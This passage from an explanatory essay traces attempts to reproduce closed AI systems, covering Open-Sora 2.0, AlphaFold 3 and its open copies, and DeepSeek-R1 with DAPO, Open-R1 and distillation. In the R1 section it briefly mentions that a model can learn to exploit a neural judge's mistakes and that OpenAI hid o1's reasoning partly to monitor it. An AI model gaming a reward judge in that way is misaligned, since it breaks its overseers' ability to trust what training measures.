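The team also asked ten professional evaluators to compare videos from 100 prompts without knowing which model had made them. Each model got one attempt per prompt, so nobody could pick the best result. Open-Sora 2.0 beat each of several competitors, including Runway's Gen-3 Alpha and HunyuanVideo, on at least two of three criteria: visual quality, following the prompt and motion. This is better evidence that the model was useful, but Sora isn't among the competitors named in the paper.

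Test results can also depend on who makes the videos, since developers who generate their own could choose settings that suit their model. VBench marks its leaderboard entries gold, silver or bronze depending on whether its own team, a partner or the model's developers generated the videos.

Tests of a closed model's outputs also measure the company's rules. In October 2026, SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, ranked models on turning images into videos. Some, including Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash, couldn't complete every task because of content moderation, time limits or restrictions on showing real people. *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, explains that each missing video counted as zero.

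Even a perfect test of outputs couldn't show how Sora worked, because two models with different compression networks and training methods can get the same score. Open-Sora 2.0 relied on another company's image generator, and nothing suggests that Sora did. Open-Sora 2.0 is good evidence that outsiders could make short videos of roughly similar measured quality for a modest sum, but much weaker evidence that they had rediscovered OpenAI's method.

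### Sora's closure and the open models of 2026

In September 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2, which added speech and sound effects, along with an app for sharing videos. The announcement, *Sora 2 is here* (OpenAI, 2025), now carries a notice that the Sora product has been unavailable since April 26, 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, dates the shutdown to March and says Sora used too much computing power. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* likewise describes cuts to side projects that needed many servers, though its title suggests that Sora may return. For now, the public can't use the product to run new comparisons, as is also the case with the original GPT-3.

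By then, several companies had released the weights of much stronger video models. The Chinese company MiniMax released H3's weights in August 2026. According to 智东西's *又一国产模型重磅开源！有声视频编辑全球第一，16家芯片及平台首日适配* (2026), H3 makes videos of up to 15 seconds with stereo sound, at resolutions up to 2K. It ranked first on Artificial Analysis's list for editing videos with sound, ahead of Google's Gemini Omni Flash.

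*英伟达团队下场！国产视频模型开源，硅谷公司上门谈授权* (江, 2026) reports that within about a month, people had downloaded H3 more than 24 million times and published over 300 models based on it. An Nvidia team used it to sharpen low-resolution videos, and the American video company Pika trained it further to generate videos in fewer steps. Some of these projects involved licensing deals with MiniMax, so the company could still make money from the weights after releasing them. Developers who can adapt a model like H3 have little practical reason to rebuild Sora from an outline.

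By November, at least one open-weights model ranked in the top three in blind comparisons by human raters, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026). Later that month the Chinese startup Sand.ai announced MAGI-2, a 480-billion-parameter model that took first place in Artificial Analysis's image-to-video ranking. 量子位's *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一* (2026) reports that MAGI-2 cost about a tenth as much per second of video as the leading closed models. Sand.ai promised to release the weights as soon as possible, but at launch it offered the model only as a paid service.

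## AlphaFold 3, published in Nature without its code

Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, in *Nature* on May 8, 2024. Their paper was far more detailed than OpenAI's web page on Sora three months earlier. It came with pseudocode, a human-readable outline of a program's steps that a computer can't run. The companies kept the working code and the weights private, and more than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest to the journal.

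### How AlphaFold 3 places the atoms

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts it from the order of the amino acids, accurately enough that two of its developers received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules, including potential drugs.

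*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a network with two main parts. The first part compares the protein with related ones from other organisms. Positions in the chain that tend to change together over evolution are probably close to each other in the folded protein. The network uses clues like this to build a table with an entry for every pair of units in the structure. A unit can be an amino acid, a building block of DNA or RNA, or a single atom of a small molecule.

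The second part uses diffusion, the method behind DALL·E 2 and Imagen, but works on the positions of atoms instead of pixels. During training, the program takes a known structure, moves its atoms by random amounts, and has the network predict their original positions. The network learns chemical details, such as the angles between bonds, from small moves and the overall arrangement from large ones. To make a new prediction, the program starts with the atoms in random positions.

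AlphaFold 3 is a generative model. It learns a range of plausible structures and samples from it, so it can give a different answer each time. Each sample is chemically detailed even when the positions of the larger pieces are uncertain. Abramson and colleagues normally ran the model from five random starting points, took five samples from each, and kept the one of these 25 structures that the model scored as most reliable. For antibodies, the results kept improving with as many as 1,000 starting points.

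The switch to diffusion also meant that AlphaFold 3 tended to produce neat structures for stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. The developers greatly reduced this problem by adding to the training data predictions from an older AlphaFold model, which usually represented such stretches as long, loose loops. Training one model on another's outputs in this way is a form of distillation. As a result, anyone who wanted to reproduce AlphaFold 3 would need a large set of predicted structures as well as the real ones in public databases.

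Abramson and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3 on PoseBusters, a set of 428 proteins bound to small, drug-like molecules. A prediction counts as correct if the small molecule's atoms are, on average, within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of their true positions. AlphaFold 3 did much better than standard docking programs, even though those programs had information from the real structure. But in 4.4% of cases it produced a mirror image of part of the molecule.

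### The protest to Nature

Ten scientists, including Wankowicz and Beltrao, complained in the letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, that researchers could use AlphaFold 3 only through a website, which at first allowed ten predictions a day. Users had to choose from a fixed list of small molecules and couldn't enter a new drug candidate, so outsiders couldn't test one of the AlphaFold 3 paper's main claims, that the model could predict how such molecules bind. The companies soon raised the limit to 20 predictions a day, which was still too few to study the method on a large set of proteins.

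One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center, had reviewed the paper for *Nature*. He repeatedly asked for the code during the review but didn't get it. According to the biotechnology magazine GEN, he told the editors that publishing without the code would be a mistake, and they didn't send him the revised version to review.

*Nature* required authors to make their code and data "promptly available to readers without undue qualifications" (quoted in Johnson, 2024, *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source*), but its editors could make exceptions. The dispute was largely about whether the exception for AlphaFold 3 was justified.

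Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, defended the journal to Retraction Watch, a website that covers problems in scientific publishing. Its article *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* quotes her saying that the journal considers many factors, including "the potential implications for biosecurity". When authors don't share code, she said, the journal works with them on alternatives such as pseudocode, which the reviewers can see.

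Skipper was describing a general policy and didn't say that AlphaFold 3 was dangerous. John Jumper, one of the paper's senior authors, reportedly told the press that the developers had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed the small added risk. Johnson, a doctoral student in computer science, looked for a statement from DeepMind giving biosecurity as the reason for withholding the code and didn't find one. He also pointed out that when DeepMind published AlphaMissense, a model for studying rare genetic diseases, in 2023, it released the source code but withheld parts of the model to prevent unsafe uses. It could have done the same with AlphaFold 3.

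DeepMind gave a commercial reason instead. Pushmeet Kohli, its vice president of research, told a *Nature* reporter that the company wanted scientists to have access without "compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". Isomorphic was already using AlphaFold 3 on its own projects and with pharmaceutical partners. The website's restrictions fit this explanation well, because they banned commercial use and prevented users from entering new drug candidates, which a rival drug developer would most want to enter.

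In an editorial on May 22, *Nature* argued that companies pay for most of the world's research but submit little of it to journals, so editors should work with them to get more of it reviewed and published. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, objected that academics had to provide their code while an industrial lab didn't. Anshul Kundaje of Stanford University called the paper an advertisement. The letter's writers accepted that companies may keep their inventions private, but thought they should then announce their results on their own websites.

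### The code DeepMind released in November

After more than 500 people had signed the letter, Kohli and Max Jaderberg of Isomorphic Labs promised on X to release the model and its weights for academic use within six months. DeepMind released them on November 11, 2024, just before the deadline.

The release let scientists run AlphaFold 3 on their own computers and enter any small molecule, but it did not let them train the model. The *Addendum* that *Nature* attached to the paper on November 27 describes the release as the "underlying inference code". DeepMind has not published the training code.

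Anyone could download the inference code for noncommercial use. To get the weights, researchers had to fill in a form, and access was granted "at Google's sole discretion", according to Google's *AlphaFold 3*. The terms covered noncommercial work by organisations such as universities, charities, news organisations and government bodies. They also banned people from using the weights or the predictions to train similar models, McKay notes in *Google DeepMind Makes AlphaFold 3 Open Source for Academia*, so scientists who received the weights couldn't use them as a shortcut to reproducing the model.

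DeepMind has since relaxed the licence for the code. The project's page, Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, now lists Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use. The weights are still restricted, so a drug company may use the code but has to find weights elsewhere.

DeepMind hadn't published the training code for AlphaFold 2 either, though the protesters often held that model up as an example of openness. It had released the weights and the code to run them, but not the processed alignments of related proteins used in training, although the raw data was public. AlQuraishi and two colleagues founded the OpenFold project in 2021 to fill these gaps. According to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*, they used four million hours of donated computing to rebuild the alignments, wrote new training code, and largely matched AlphaFold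 2 on their first training run.

If DeepMind had released AlphaFold 3's inference code and weights with the paper, as it did for AlphaFold 2, scientists could have run and examined the model six months sooner. Anyone who wanted to train a new version would still have had to write the training code.

### How long the copies took

Wankowicz and colleagues predicted that turning the pseudocode into a program that performed roughly as well as AlphaFold 3 would take months of effort. Several groups started almost immediately, so their release dates are a fairly direct test of that prediction.

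| Model | Developer | Release | Time after the paper | Commercial use of the downloadable model at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery, a US start-up | September 2024 | 4 months | No |
| Protenix | ByteDance, owner of TikTok | By November 2024 | 6 months or less | No |
| Boltz-1 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | November 2024 | 6 months | Yes |
| OpenFold3-preview | OpenFold | October 2025 | Almost 18 months | Yes |
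| OpenFold3-preview2 | OpenFold | March 2026 | 22 months | Yes |

The prediction was right, though too optimistic about OpenFold. The MIT team spent four months on Boltz-1, even though they specialised in this kind of model. The Chinese company Baidu also had a version of AlphaFold 3 by November 2024, and the start-up Ligo Biosciences had released one with some of the original's abilities.

The groups released different parts of their work. Chai Discovery released weights and inference code but kept its training code private, so others could use Chai-1 but not reproduce its training. It had also changed AlphaFold 3's design by adding information from a language model trained on protein sequences. ByteDance published the training code for Protenix, and its team reported having to clarify ambiguous steps and correct typographical errors in DeepMind's description. The MIT team released its whole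 training pipeline. It had followed AlphaFold 3's general approach, tried changes to the diffusion method, and kept the ones that improved accuracy most.

Chai Discovery soon reported that its model Chai-1 got 77% of the small-molecule structures in the PoseBusters benchmark right, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. The difference is about four of the 428 structures, so the two were effectively tied. Outsiders could compare results structure by structure because DeepMind had published AlphaFold 3's predictions for this benchmark with the paper, but they had no such file for most of its other tests.

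MIT News' *MIT researchers introduce Boltz-1, a fully open-source model for predicting biomolecular structures* reports that Boltz-1 was as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a varied set of structures. Wankowicz was more reserved in October 2025, saying that earlier copies had "gotten close, but not super precise".

The copies may have fallen furthest behind on antibodies. Isomorphic later tested its newer system, IsoDDE, on 334 unfamiliar pairs of antibodies and their targets. It reported that IsoDDE made 2.3 times as many highly accurate predictions as AlphaFold 3, and 19.8 times as many as Boltz-2, the MIT team's second model. By those figures, AlphaFold 3 made about 8.6 times as many as Boltz-2. Isomorphic has a commercial interest in this comparison, and the result depends on how many samples each model could draw. Still, a test on small molecules could easily miss a gap that large, because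 the models score about the same on them.

### What OpenFold3's developers had to work out

AlphaFold 3's supplement was detailed by the standards of commercial AI, with pseudocode, diagrams, input features and tables of hyperparameters. All the raw scientific data was also public. Reproducing the model still required a lot of work, as OpenFold3's history shows.

Recreating the training data was the largest job. DeepMind had added tens of millions of AlphaFold 2's most confident predictions to the real structures, and had computed far more alignments than for AlphaFold 2. It described how to make this data but didn't release it. OpenFold had to run the predictions again, including a set based on 13 million sequences from MGnify, a public database of microbial genes. SandboxAQ, a company that contributed to the project, puts the total at 40 million synthetic structures and 300,000 experimental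 ones. Producing the data took 40 million CPU hours, ten times the donated hours used for the first OpenFold's alignments. The project used another 5 million GPU hours for work other than training.

Real structures also need preparation, because thousands of biologists recorded the Protein Data Bank's contents in inconsistent ways over about 70 years of experiments. Jeremy Wohlwend, one of Boltz-1's lead developers, spent "a lot of long nights wrestling with these data" and said there was no shortcut to the knowledge the work required. DeepMind's data-preparation code would have shown how its team handled these inconsistencies.

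OpenFold's developers also had to balance accuracy across different kinds of prediction. AlphaFold 3 learns from proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules at once, and improving one kind of prediction can make another worse. Abramson and colleagues had seen some abilities peak early in training and then decline while others were still improving, probably because the model had begun memorising a small set of examples. They changed how often they sampled each kind of data, and chose the final checkpoint using a weighted average of many scores. Their supplement lists the weights, but these suited DeepMind's own data and code. AlQuraishi told Understanding AI that finding the right trade-offs was "quite challenging" and that OpenFold3 needed more attention during training than the first OpenFold.

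Woody Sherman, who chairs OpenFold's executive committee, said in Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* that AlphaFold 3's creators knew tricks that appeared in neither the code nor the supplement, including technical settings for certain parts of the calculation. His team did its best to match them, but some differences remained. Connor Leahy had the same problem when he tried to reproduce GPT-2.

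### The drug companies that paid for OpenFold3

Universities rarely have the computing power for a project like this. OpenFold got much of its support from pharmaceutical companies, which are usually protective of their own research but didn't want to depend on Google for an important tool. Members get early access to the models and can vote on research priorities. Everyone else, including companies that paid nothing, gets the finished model under Apache 2.0.

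Mallory Tollefson, OpenFold's business development manager, estimated in December 2025 that the project had used about $17 million of donated computing. AlQuraishi put the cost of the dataset alone at around $15 million. If both figures are right, nearly 90% of the computing went into rebuilding data that DeepMind already had, and about $2 million went into everything else, including training. If DeepMind had released just the training code, OpenFold would still have needed most of that computing, though it might have avoided months of programming and failed experiments.

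Understanding AI divides the $17 million by 37 participants and argues that each share, about $460,000, is less than a licence from a supplier such as Isomorphic would cost. The donors didn't contribute equal shares, but the calculation shows why a shared model appeals to companies that compete in almost everything else.

A consortium can be slow. In November 2024, BiopharmaTrend's *AlphaFold3 Goes Open Source* reported that the team expected to release OpenFold3 by the end of that year, but the first preview came out on October 28, 2025. By then, many scientists who needed an open model were using Boltz-2, which could also estimate how strongly a drug candidate binds to a protein. Boltz has since become a company. It says it will keep its models open and charge for services, but it could later restrict them.

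The October preview did not yet perform as well as AlphaFold 3 on every type of molecule. OpenFold listed that as future work, along with releasing the training data and instructions. The developers claimed to match AlphaFold 3 only on single RNA molecules, which no other open model had managed.

Five drug companies had already made plans for a private version of OpenFold3. Only about 2% of the structures in public databases include a molecule with drug-like properties, while drug companies have thousands of unpublished ones. Each of the five trains a copy of OpenFold3 on 4,000 to 8,000 of its own structures. Apheris, the Berlin company that runs the arrangement, then combines the trained copies into one model and sends it back for another round, so the companies never show each other their data. Only the participants can use the resulting model, so if it works well, the best version of OpenFold3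 may be unavailable to the public.

The public version has improved considerably since the first preview. On March 13, 2026, the OpenFold Consortium released a second preview with new weights, training and inference code, evaluation scripts and the training data, and reported that it was competitive with AlphaFold 3 on most types of molecule. The *of3p2 technical report* describes it as "near AF3 parity" and as the only copy at that level that others can train from scratch. The developers made these assessments themselves and did not claim full parity. OpenFold's software package page lists preview2 as the latest version and still describes the model as a research preview. Anyone with enough computing power can now repeat the training, which they can't do with AlphaFold 3 itself.

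### IsoDDE, announced without a method

By the time OpenFold had nearly caught up with AlphaFold 3, Isomorphic had a newer system. On February 10, 2026, it announced the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE) and posted a 27-page technical report, *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026). The report gives many results but almost no indication of how to achieve them. It didn't have to meet a journal's requirements, and Isomorphic credited it to a team instead of named authors. Publishing this way was close to what the 2024 letter had recommended for companies that want to keep their methods secret.

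Isomorphic Labs (2026) compared IsoDDE with AlphaFold 3 on its website, using Runs N' Poses, a benchmark of proteins bound to small molecules. The benchmark groups its examples by how similar they are to structures a model may have seen in training. IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the least similar group. This matters to drug developers because they often work on proteins and molecules that nobody has studied together.

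IsoDDE also estimates how strongly a molecule will bind. Isomorphic says IsoDDE outperformed every other deep-learning method on three public tests, and could even beat slow physics simulations that start from an experimentally measured structure. IsoDDE located a binding site on the protein cereblon using only the protein's amino-acid sequence. Other researchers had recently found the site by experiment, and it is invisible when nothing is bound to it.

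In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, AlQuraishi called IsoDDE a major advance, on the scale of a new AlphaFold. He was most impressed by its results on unfamiliar molecules, which made him think Isomorphic had found something new. But he said "we know nothing of the details". Jaderberg, Isomorphic's president, said the models were "profoundly different" from other groups' and that the company had no plans to explain how they worked. He hoped the results would spur on other teams.

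Without more detail, researchers disagreed about what they would need to copy. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at Takeda Pharmaceuticals, noted that Isomorphic had tried hard to get private structures from drug companies, and that outsiders couldn't tell how much these had helped. If the private data made the difference, better programming alone would not close the gap. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-1 and Boltz-2, doubted that private data was essential, because his own team was still making large gains with public data. Isomorphic's director of machine learning would say only that the company used public, synthetic and licensed data. The AlphaFold 3 paper had listed every database, so its critics did not face this uncertainty.

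That difference also partly supports *Nature*'s editorial. Peer review didn't make DeepMind release the code, but the paper came with a long supplement that at least four groups used to build working models. Groups trying to reproduce IsoDDE have only its scores to aim for.

Aureka (2026), an AI drug discovery company, tried to offer an alternative anyway by releasing OpenDDE (Open Drug Discovery Engine) in July 2026. Toolome's *OpenDDE*, a directory entry, describes it as a preview of a model for predicting, designing and improving molecules, with code under Apache 2.0. Despite the similar name, OpenDDE is better understood as a competitor to Isomorphic's system than as a reproduction of it, because Aureka couldn't follow Isomorphic's unpublished method.

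DeepMind seems unlikely to publish a successor to AlphaFold 3 soon. In August 2026, Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* reported that the company had dissolved its AlphaFold team and that some members had moved to Isomorphic. AlphaFold had brought Google prestige but little direct revenue, and giving it away had reportedly caused friction inside the company. John Moult, who co-founded the main contest for predicting protein structures, doubted that the breakup would do much harm, because other groups were carrying on the work.

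Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced in November that it had raised $5 billion to expand its "proprietary" engine and develop its own medicines, none of which had yet reached clinical trials. When AlphaFold 3 came out, the chemist and blogger Derek Lowe warned that an accurate structure doesn't show whether a drug will be safe or survive in the body. IsoDDE's published results don't show this either.

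## DeepSeek-R1, released with its weights but not its training code

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a language model that works through a problem in writing before it gives an answer. The company kept the weights and training method private and hid most of what the model wrote before its answer. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with similar scores, along with its weights and a paper describing how it was trained. DeepSeek did not release the training code or data, and some groups that followed the paper got much weaker results.

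### What OpenAI hid and what DeepSeek published

Reasoning models such as o1 and R1 write out their working, which researchers call a chain of thought. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 would have placed among the top 500 US students on the AIME, a qualifying test for the national mathematics olympiad. OpenAI credited large-scale reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, but did not explain how its algorithm worked.

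People who used o1 saw only a summary of its reasoning. OpenAI wanted to monitor the full reasoning, so it avoided training the model to make that text acceptable to users. It gave this and "competitive advantage" as reasons for not showing them the text. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison, who was unhappy with the decision, took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI didn't want other developers to train their models on o1's reasoning.

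*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares the new model with OpenAI's December 2024 version of o1. DeepSeek had trouble getting API access to o1 from mainland China, so it used OpenAI's own figures.

| Test | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2,061 | 2,029 |

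DeepSeek published the weights of the 671-billion-parameter R1, an experimental version called R1-Zero, and six smaller models it had trained on R1's outputs. Anyone who ran R1 could read its full chain of thought. DeepSeek said it was releasing the models to support researchers, but it did not release the training code, the problems and worked solutions used in training, or many of the settings.

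### Learning from answers a program can check

R1-Zero started as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a large model that had only been pre-trained. DeepSeek gave it problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming and told it to write out its reasoning, then its answer. A program compared its final answers to mathematics problems with the correct ones and ran its code on test cases. The model received one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

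DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without showing it worked solutions, and the reward did not depend on how the model reached an answer. DeepSeek also avoided having a second neural network judge the answers, because a model can learn to exploit such a judge's mistakes. Over thousands of training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to check its work and try other approaches.

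R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. To make R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples, then applied the same kind of reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct solutions, added 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing, and fine-tuned the base model again on all 800,000. A final round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

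### How GRPO updates the model

The reinforcement learning method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). An older method, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an answer is going. GRPO replaces that network by having the model answer each problem several times and comparing the answers with one another.

Suppose the model gives G answers, and answer i earns the reward rᵢ. GRPO calculates the answer's advantage, Aᵢ, from the group's mean reward m and standard deviation s:

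Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

If one answer out of four is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong answer has one of about −0.58. The update makes the correct answer more likely and the others less likely. If all four are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

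The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is:

J = (1/G) Σᵢ [min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD]

Here ρᵢ is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model generated it. The clip function limits ρᵢ to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, so changing the probability by more than that at once doesn't improve the objective. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets how heavily to penalise that movement.

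DeepSeek's January paper gives this formula without values for G, ε or β, and treats each answer as a single unit. Other groups' versions of GRPO calculate ρ for every token, average within each answer and then average across the answers, and choices like these turned out to matter.

### DAPO and the 17-point gap

DeepSeek had also tried its reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had released publicly. After more than 10,000 training steps, the model scored 47% on AIME 2024. This result was a much easier target for outsiders than R1, because they could download the same starting model and needed far less computing power.

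In March 2025 a team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong described its own attempt in *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). With ordinary GRPO, the same model reached only 30%. The team then made five cumulative changes and exceeded DeepSeek's score.

| Training method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's run | 47% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 30% |
| + ignore answers that were cut off | 36% |
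| + raise the upper clipping limit | 38% |
| + penalise long answers gradually | 41% |
| + give every token equal weight | 42% |
| + skip problems that teach nothing | 50% |

The first change was to leave answers that ran past the length limit out of the update. The program cut these answers off and had been scoring them as wrong, even if the reasoning was sound up to that point. Leaving them out made training more stable and added six points.

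The second concerned clipping. Most developers set the clipping limit, ε, to 0.2, so an update can raise a token's probability by at most a fifth. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. For a token at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability of 1, so clipping doesn't restrain it. The model soon settled on its likeliest wording, and its answers to a problem became nearly identical, which left it few new approaches to learn from.

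Yu and colleagues raised the upper limit to 0.28 but left the lower one at 0.2, because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens down to zero. With the higher limit, a token with probability 0.01 can reach 0.0128 after one round of sampling, instead of 0.012. These increases compound, so at the maximum rate the token would need 16 rounds to reach 0.5, instead of 22.

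Next, the team brought back a penalty for length, but made it gradual. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one −1. Answers of up to 16,384 tokens lost nothing for length. Beyond that, the penalty grew linearly, reaching a full point at 20,480 tokens.

The fourth change was to average over all the tokens in the group. Ordinary GRPO gives each answer equal weight, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. The model therefore learned too little from good long answers and was barely penalized for bad ones that rambled or repeated themselves. The new averaging added only one point, but it kept answer length under better control.

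The last change added eight points. When all the answers to a problem are equally good, none has an advantage over the others, so the problem contributes nothing to the update. This happened more often as the model improved, because it got more problems right on every attempt. Yu and colleagues kept drawing problems until they had filled each batch with ones that had both right and wrong answers. The program threw away the other answers it had generated, but the model needed fewer steps, and total training time hardly changed.

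The team also dropped the penalty for moving away from the reference copy, because it expected a reasoning model to end up far from where it started. It prepared 17,000 mathematics problems and rewrote them so that every answer was a whole number, which a program can check reliably. For example, if the answer was 11 − 2√6, the team changed the problem so that the answer was the sum of 11, 2 and 6. It published the training code and the dataset so other groups could repeat the run.

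### Did DeepSeek leave out something important?

Yu and colleagues concluded that DeepSeek's paper "may have" omitted critical training details, and noted that other groups had also struggled to match its results. A 17-point gap on the same starting model is unlikely to be chance, because it amounts to about five of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 and the team averaged its scores over 32 attempts at the test.

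But the two runs differed in more than the method. DeepSeek trained on mathematics, programming and science, while the ByteDance team used only mathematics. DeepSeek hadn't published its settings, so the 30% partly reflects the settings the ByteDance team chose. The two groups also allowed different amounts of randomness in the answers when they tested their models. Finding the cause of the gap would require running DeepSeek's code on DeepSeek's data.

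Outsiders also can't tell from the five changes what DeepSeek did. Yu and colleagues added them in a fixed order, so the last one, which added eight points, might have added fewer if it had come first. Other groups reached a similar score in other ways. Open-Reasoner-Zero, for example, used PPO instead of GRPO and got 48.1% from the same starting model. DeepSeek may have used some of DAPO's changes, different ones, or just better data.

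A later, longer version of *DeepSeek-R1* shows that the January paper left out at least one detail of the method. DeepSeek regularly replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model. With a fixed copy, the penalty would have held the model closer and closer to its starting point as training went on. The longer version also gives more detail about the data, which included about 26,000 mathematics problems, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, but DeepSeek didn't release them.

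It also shows how much one setting can matter. When DeepSeek compared PPO with GRPO on a smaller model, PPO did considerably worse with a setting called λ at its usual value of 0.95. With λ at 1.0, PPO did almost as well as GRPO. Open-Reasoner-Zero had also found that 1.0 worked well. A team that knew only the name of the method could easily have used the usual value and decided that PPO didn't work.

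Much of the added detail came from peer review. *Nature* published the paper in September 2025, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the referees' comments led DeepSeek to clarify technical points and the kinds of data it had used. The company also disclosed that training R1 had cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. The referee Subbarao Kambhampati said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand". As with AlphaFold 3, though, *Nature* published the paper without the training code.

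### Open-R1, an attempt at the whole process

Hugging Face set out to rebuild everything DeepSeek had withheld, and its *Open R1* (2025) lays out three steps. The first is to recreate DeepSeek's small models by training on R1's outputs. The second is to repeat the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, which would probably require large new sets of problems. The third is to go from a base model to a finished reasoning model in several stages, as DeepSeek did with R1.

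The project announced in May 2025 that it had completed the first step. It had collected 350,000 of R1's solutions in mathematics, programming and science, checked them, and used them to train a model with 7 billion parameters. The project hasn't marked either of the other two steps as complete on its page, although it provides code for GRPO there. The table compares the project's model with DeepSeek's model of the same size, using Hugging Face's test results for both.

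| Test | Open-R1's model | DeepSeek's model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.7% | 51.3% |
| MATH-500 | 89.0% | 93.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 52.8% | 52.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.4% | 37.4% |

The copy is about as good as the original overall, though clearly worse on MATH-500. It is also much better documented, with a model page, Hugging Face's *OpenR1-Distill-7B*, that links to the code and to the training and test logs.

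DeepSeek had reported 55.5% on AIME for its model, rather than 51.3%. When Hugging Face tested the same weights again, it got 50.8%. For the largest of the six small models, it got 63.0% where DeepSeek had reported 70.0%. DeepSeek had averaged the results of between 4 and 64 answers per problem, but didn't say how many it used for each test. Hugging Face thinks this probably explains the differences. Since two groups can get scores several points apart from the same weights, a gap of two or three points between a copy and its original is little evidence that one is better.

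### What other groups had learned after 100 days

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reviews the attempts to reproduce R1's methods. The attempts it compares used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, so they tested those methods at a small fraction of R1's size.

Several groups training 32-billion-parameter models matched or beat the 47% that DeepSeek got from reinforcement learning alone. Besides DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, SRPO reached 50.0%, and VAPO, which borrowed from both DAPO and PPO, reached 60.4%. Zhang and colleagues see little theoretical difference between the algorithms. Most of the changes were practical ways to keep training stable.

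The groups agreed more about data than about algorithms. The most useful problems were those the model solved only some of the time. It had nothing left to learn from problems it always solved, and those it always failed often contained an error or had an answer that a program couldn't check. Many groups therefore tested each problem on an existing model first and discarded the easiest and hardest. They also removed proofs and multiple-choice questions.

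The results conflicted on other points. Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork-OR1 found that the penalty for moving away from the reference copy held the model back, but two other groups kept it and still made large gains. Skywork-OR1 also tried ignoring answers that were cut off, which had given DAPO its first six points, but this didn't help later in training, when it allowed much longer answers. A fix that works in one setup may do nothing in another, so a list of fixes can't fully replace the original code.

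The survey also reports that some of the growth in the length of R1-Zero's answers, one of DeepSeek's best-known observations, may have been a side effect of the GRPO formula. DeepSeek presented the growth as a sign that the model had learned to spend more time on hard problems. But GRPO divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, which favours long wrong answers over short ones. Another group noticed this and removed the division in a variant called Dr. GRPO. With that change, the model used fewer tokens and reasoned just as well.

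### Distillation, a cheaper route

DeepSeek made its six small models by distilling R1 into existing Qwen and Llama models. It fine-tuned those models on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1. The examples contained about 4.3 billion tokens, far fewer than the trillions used in pre-training. DeepSeek used no reinforcement learning on the small models.

The distilled version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while the same base model scored 47% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. A small model may never find a good solution to a hard problem on its own, but distillation gives it complete solutions from the start. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was cheaper and more effective for small models, but that going beyond the best existing models might still take larger base models and more reinforcement learning.

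DeepSeek didn't publish its 800,000 examples, but anyone could generate new ones with R1. The survey lists several groups that did so and then trained models with 32 billion parameters:

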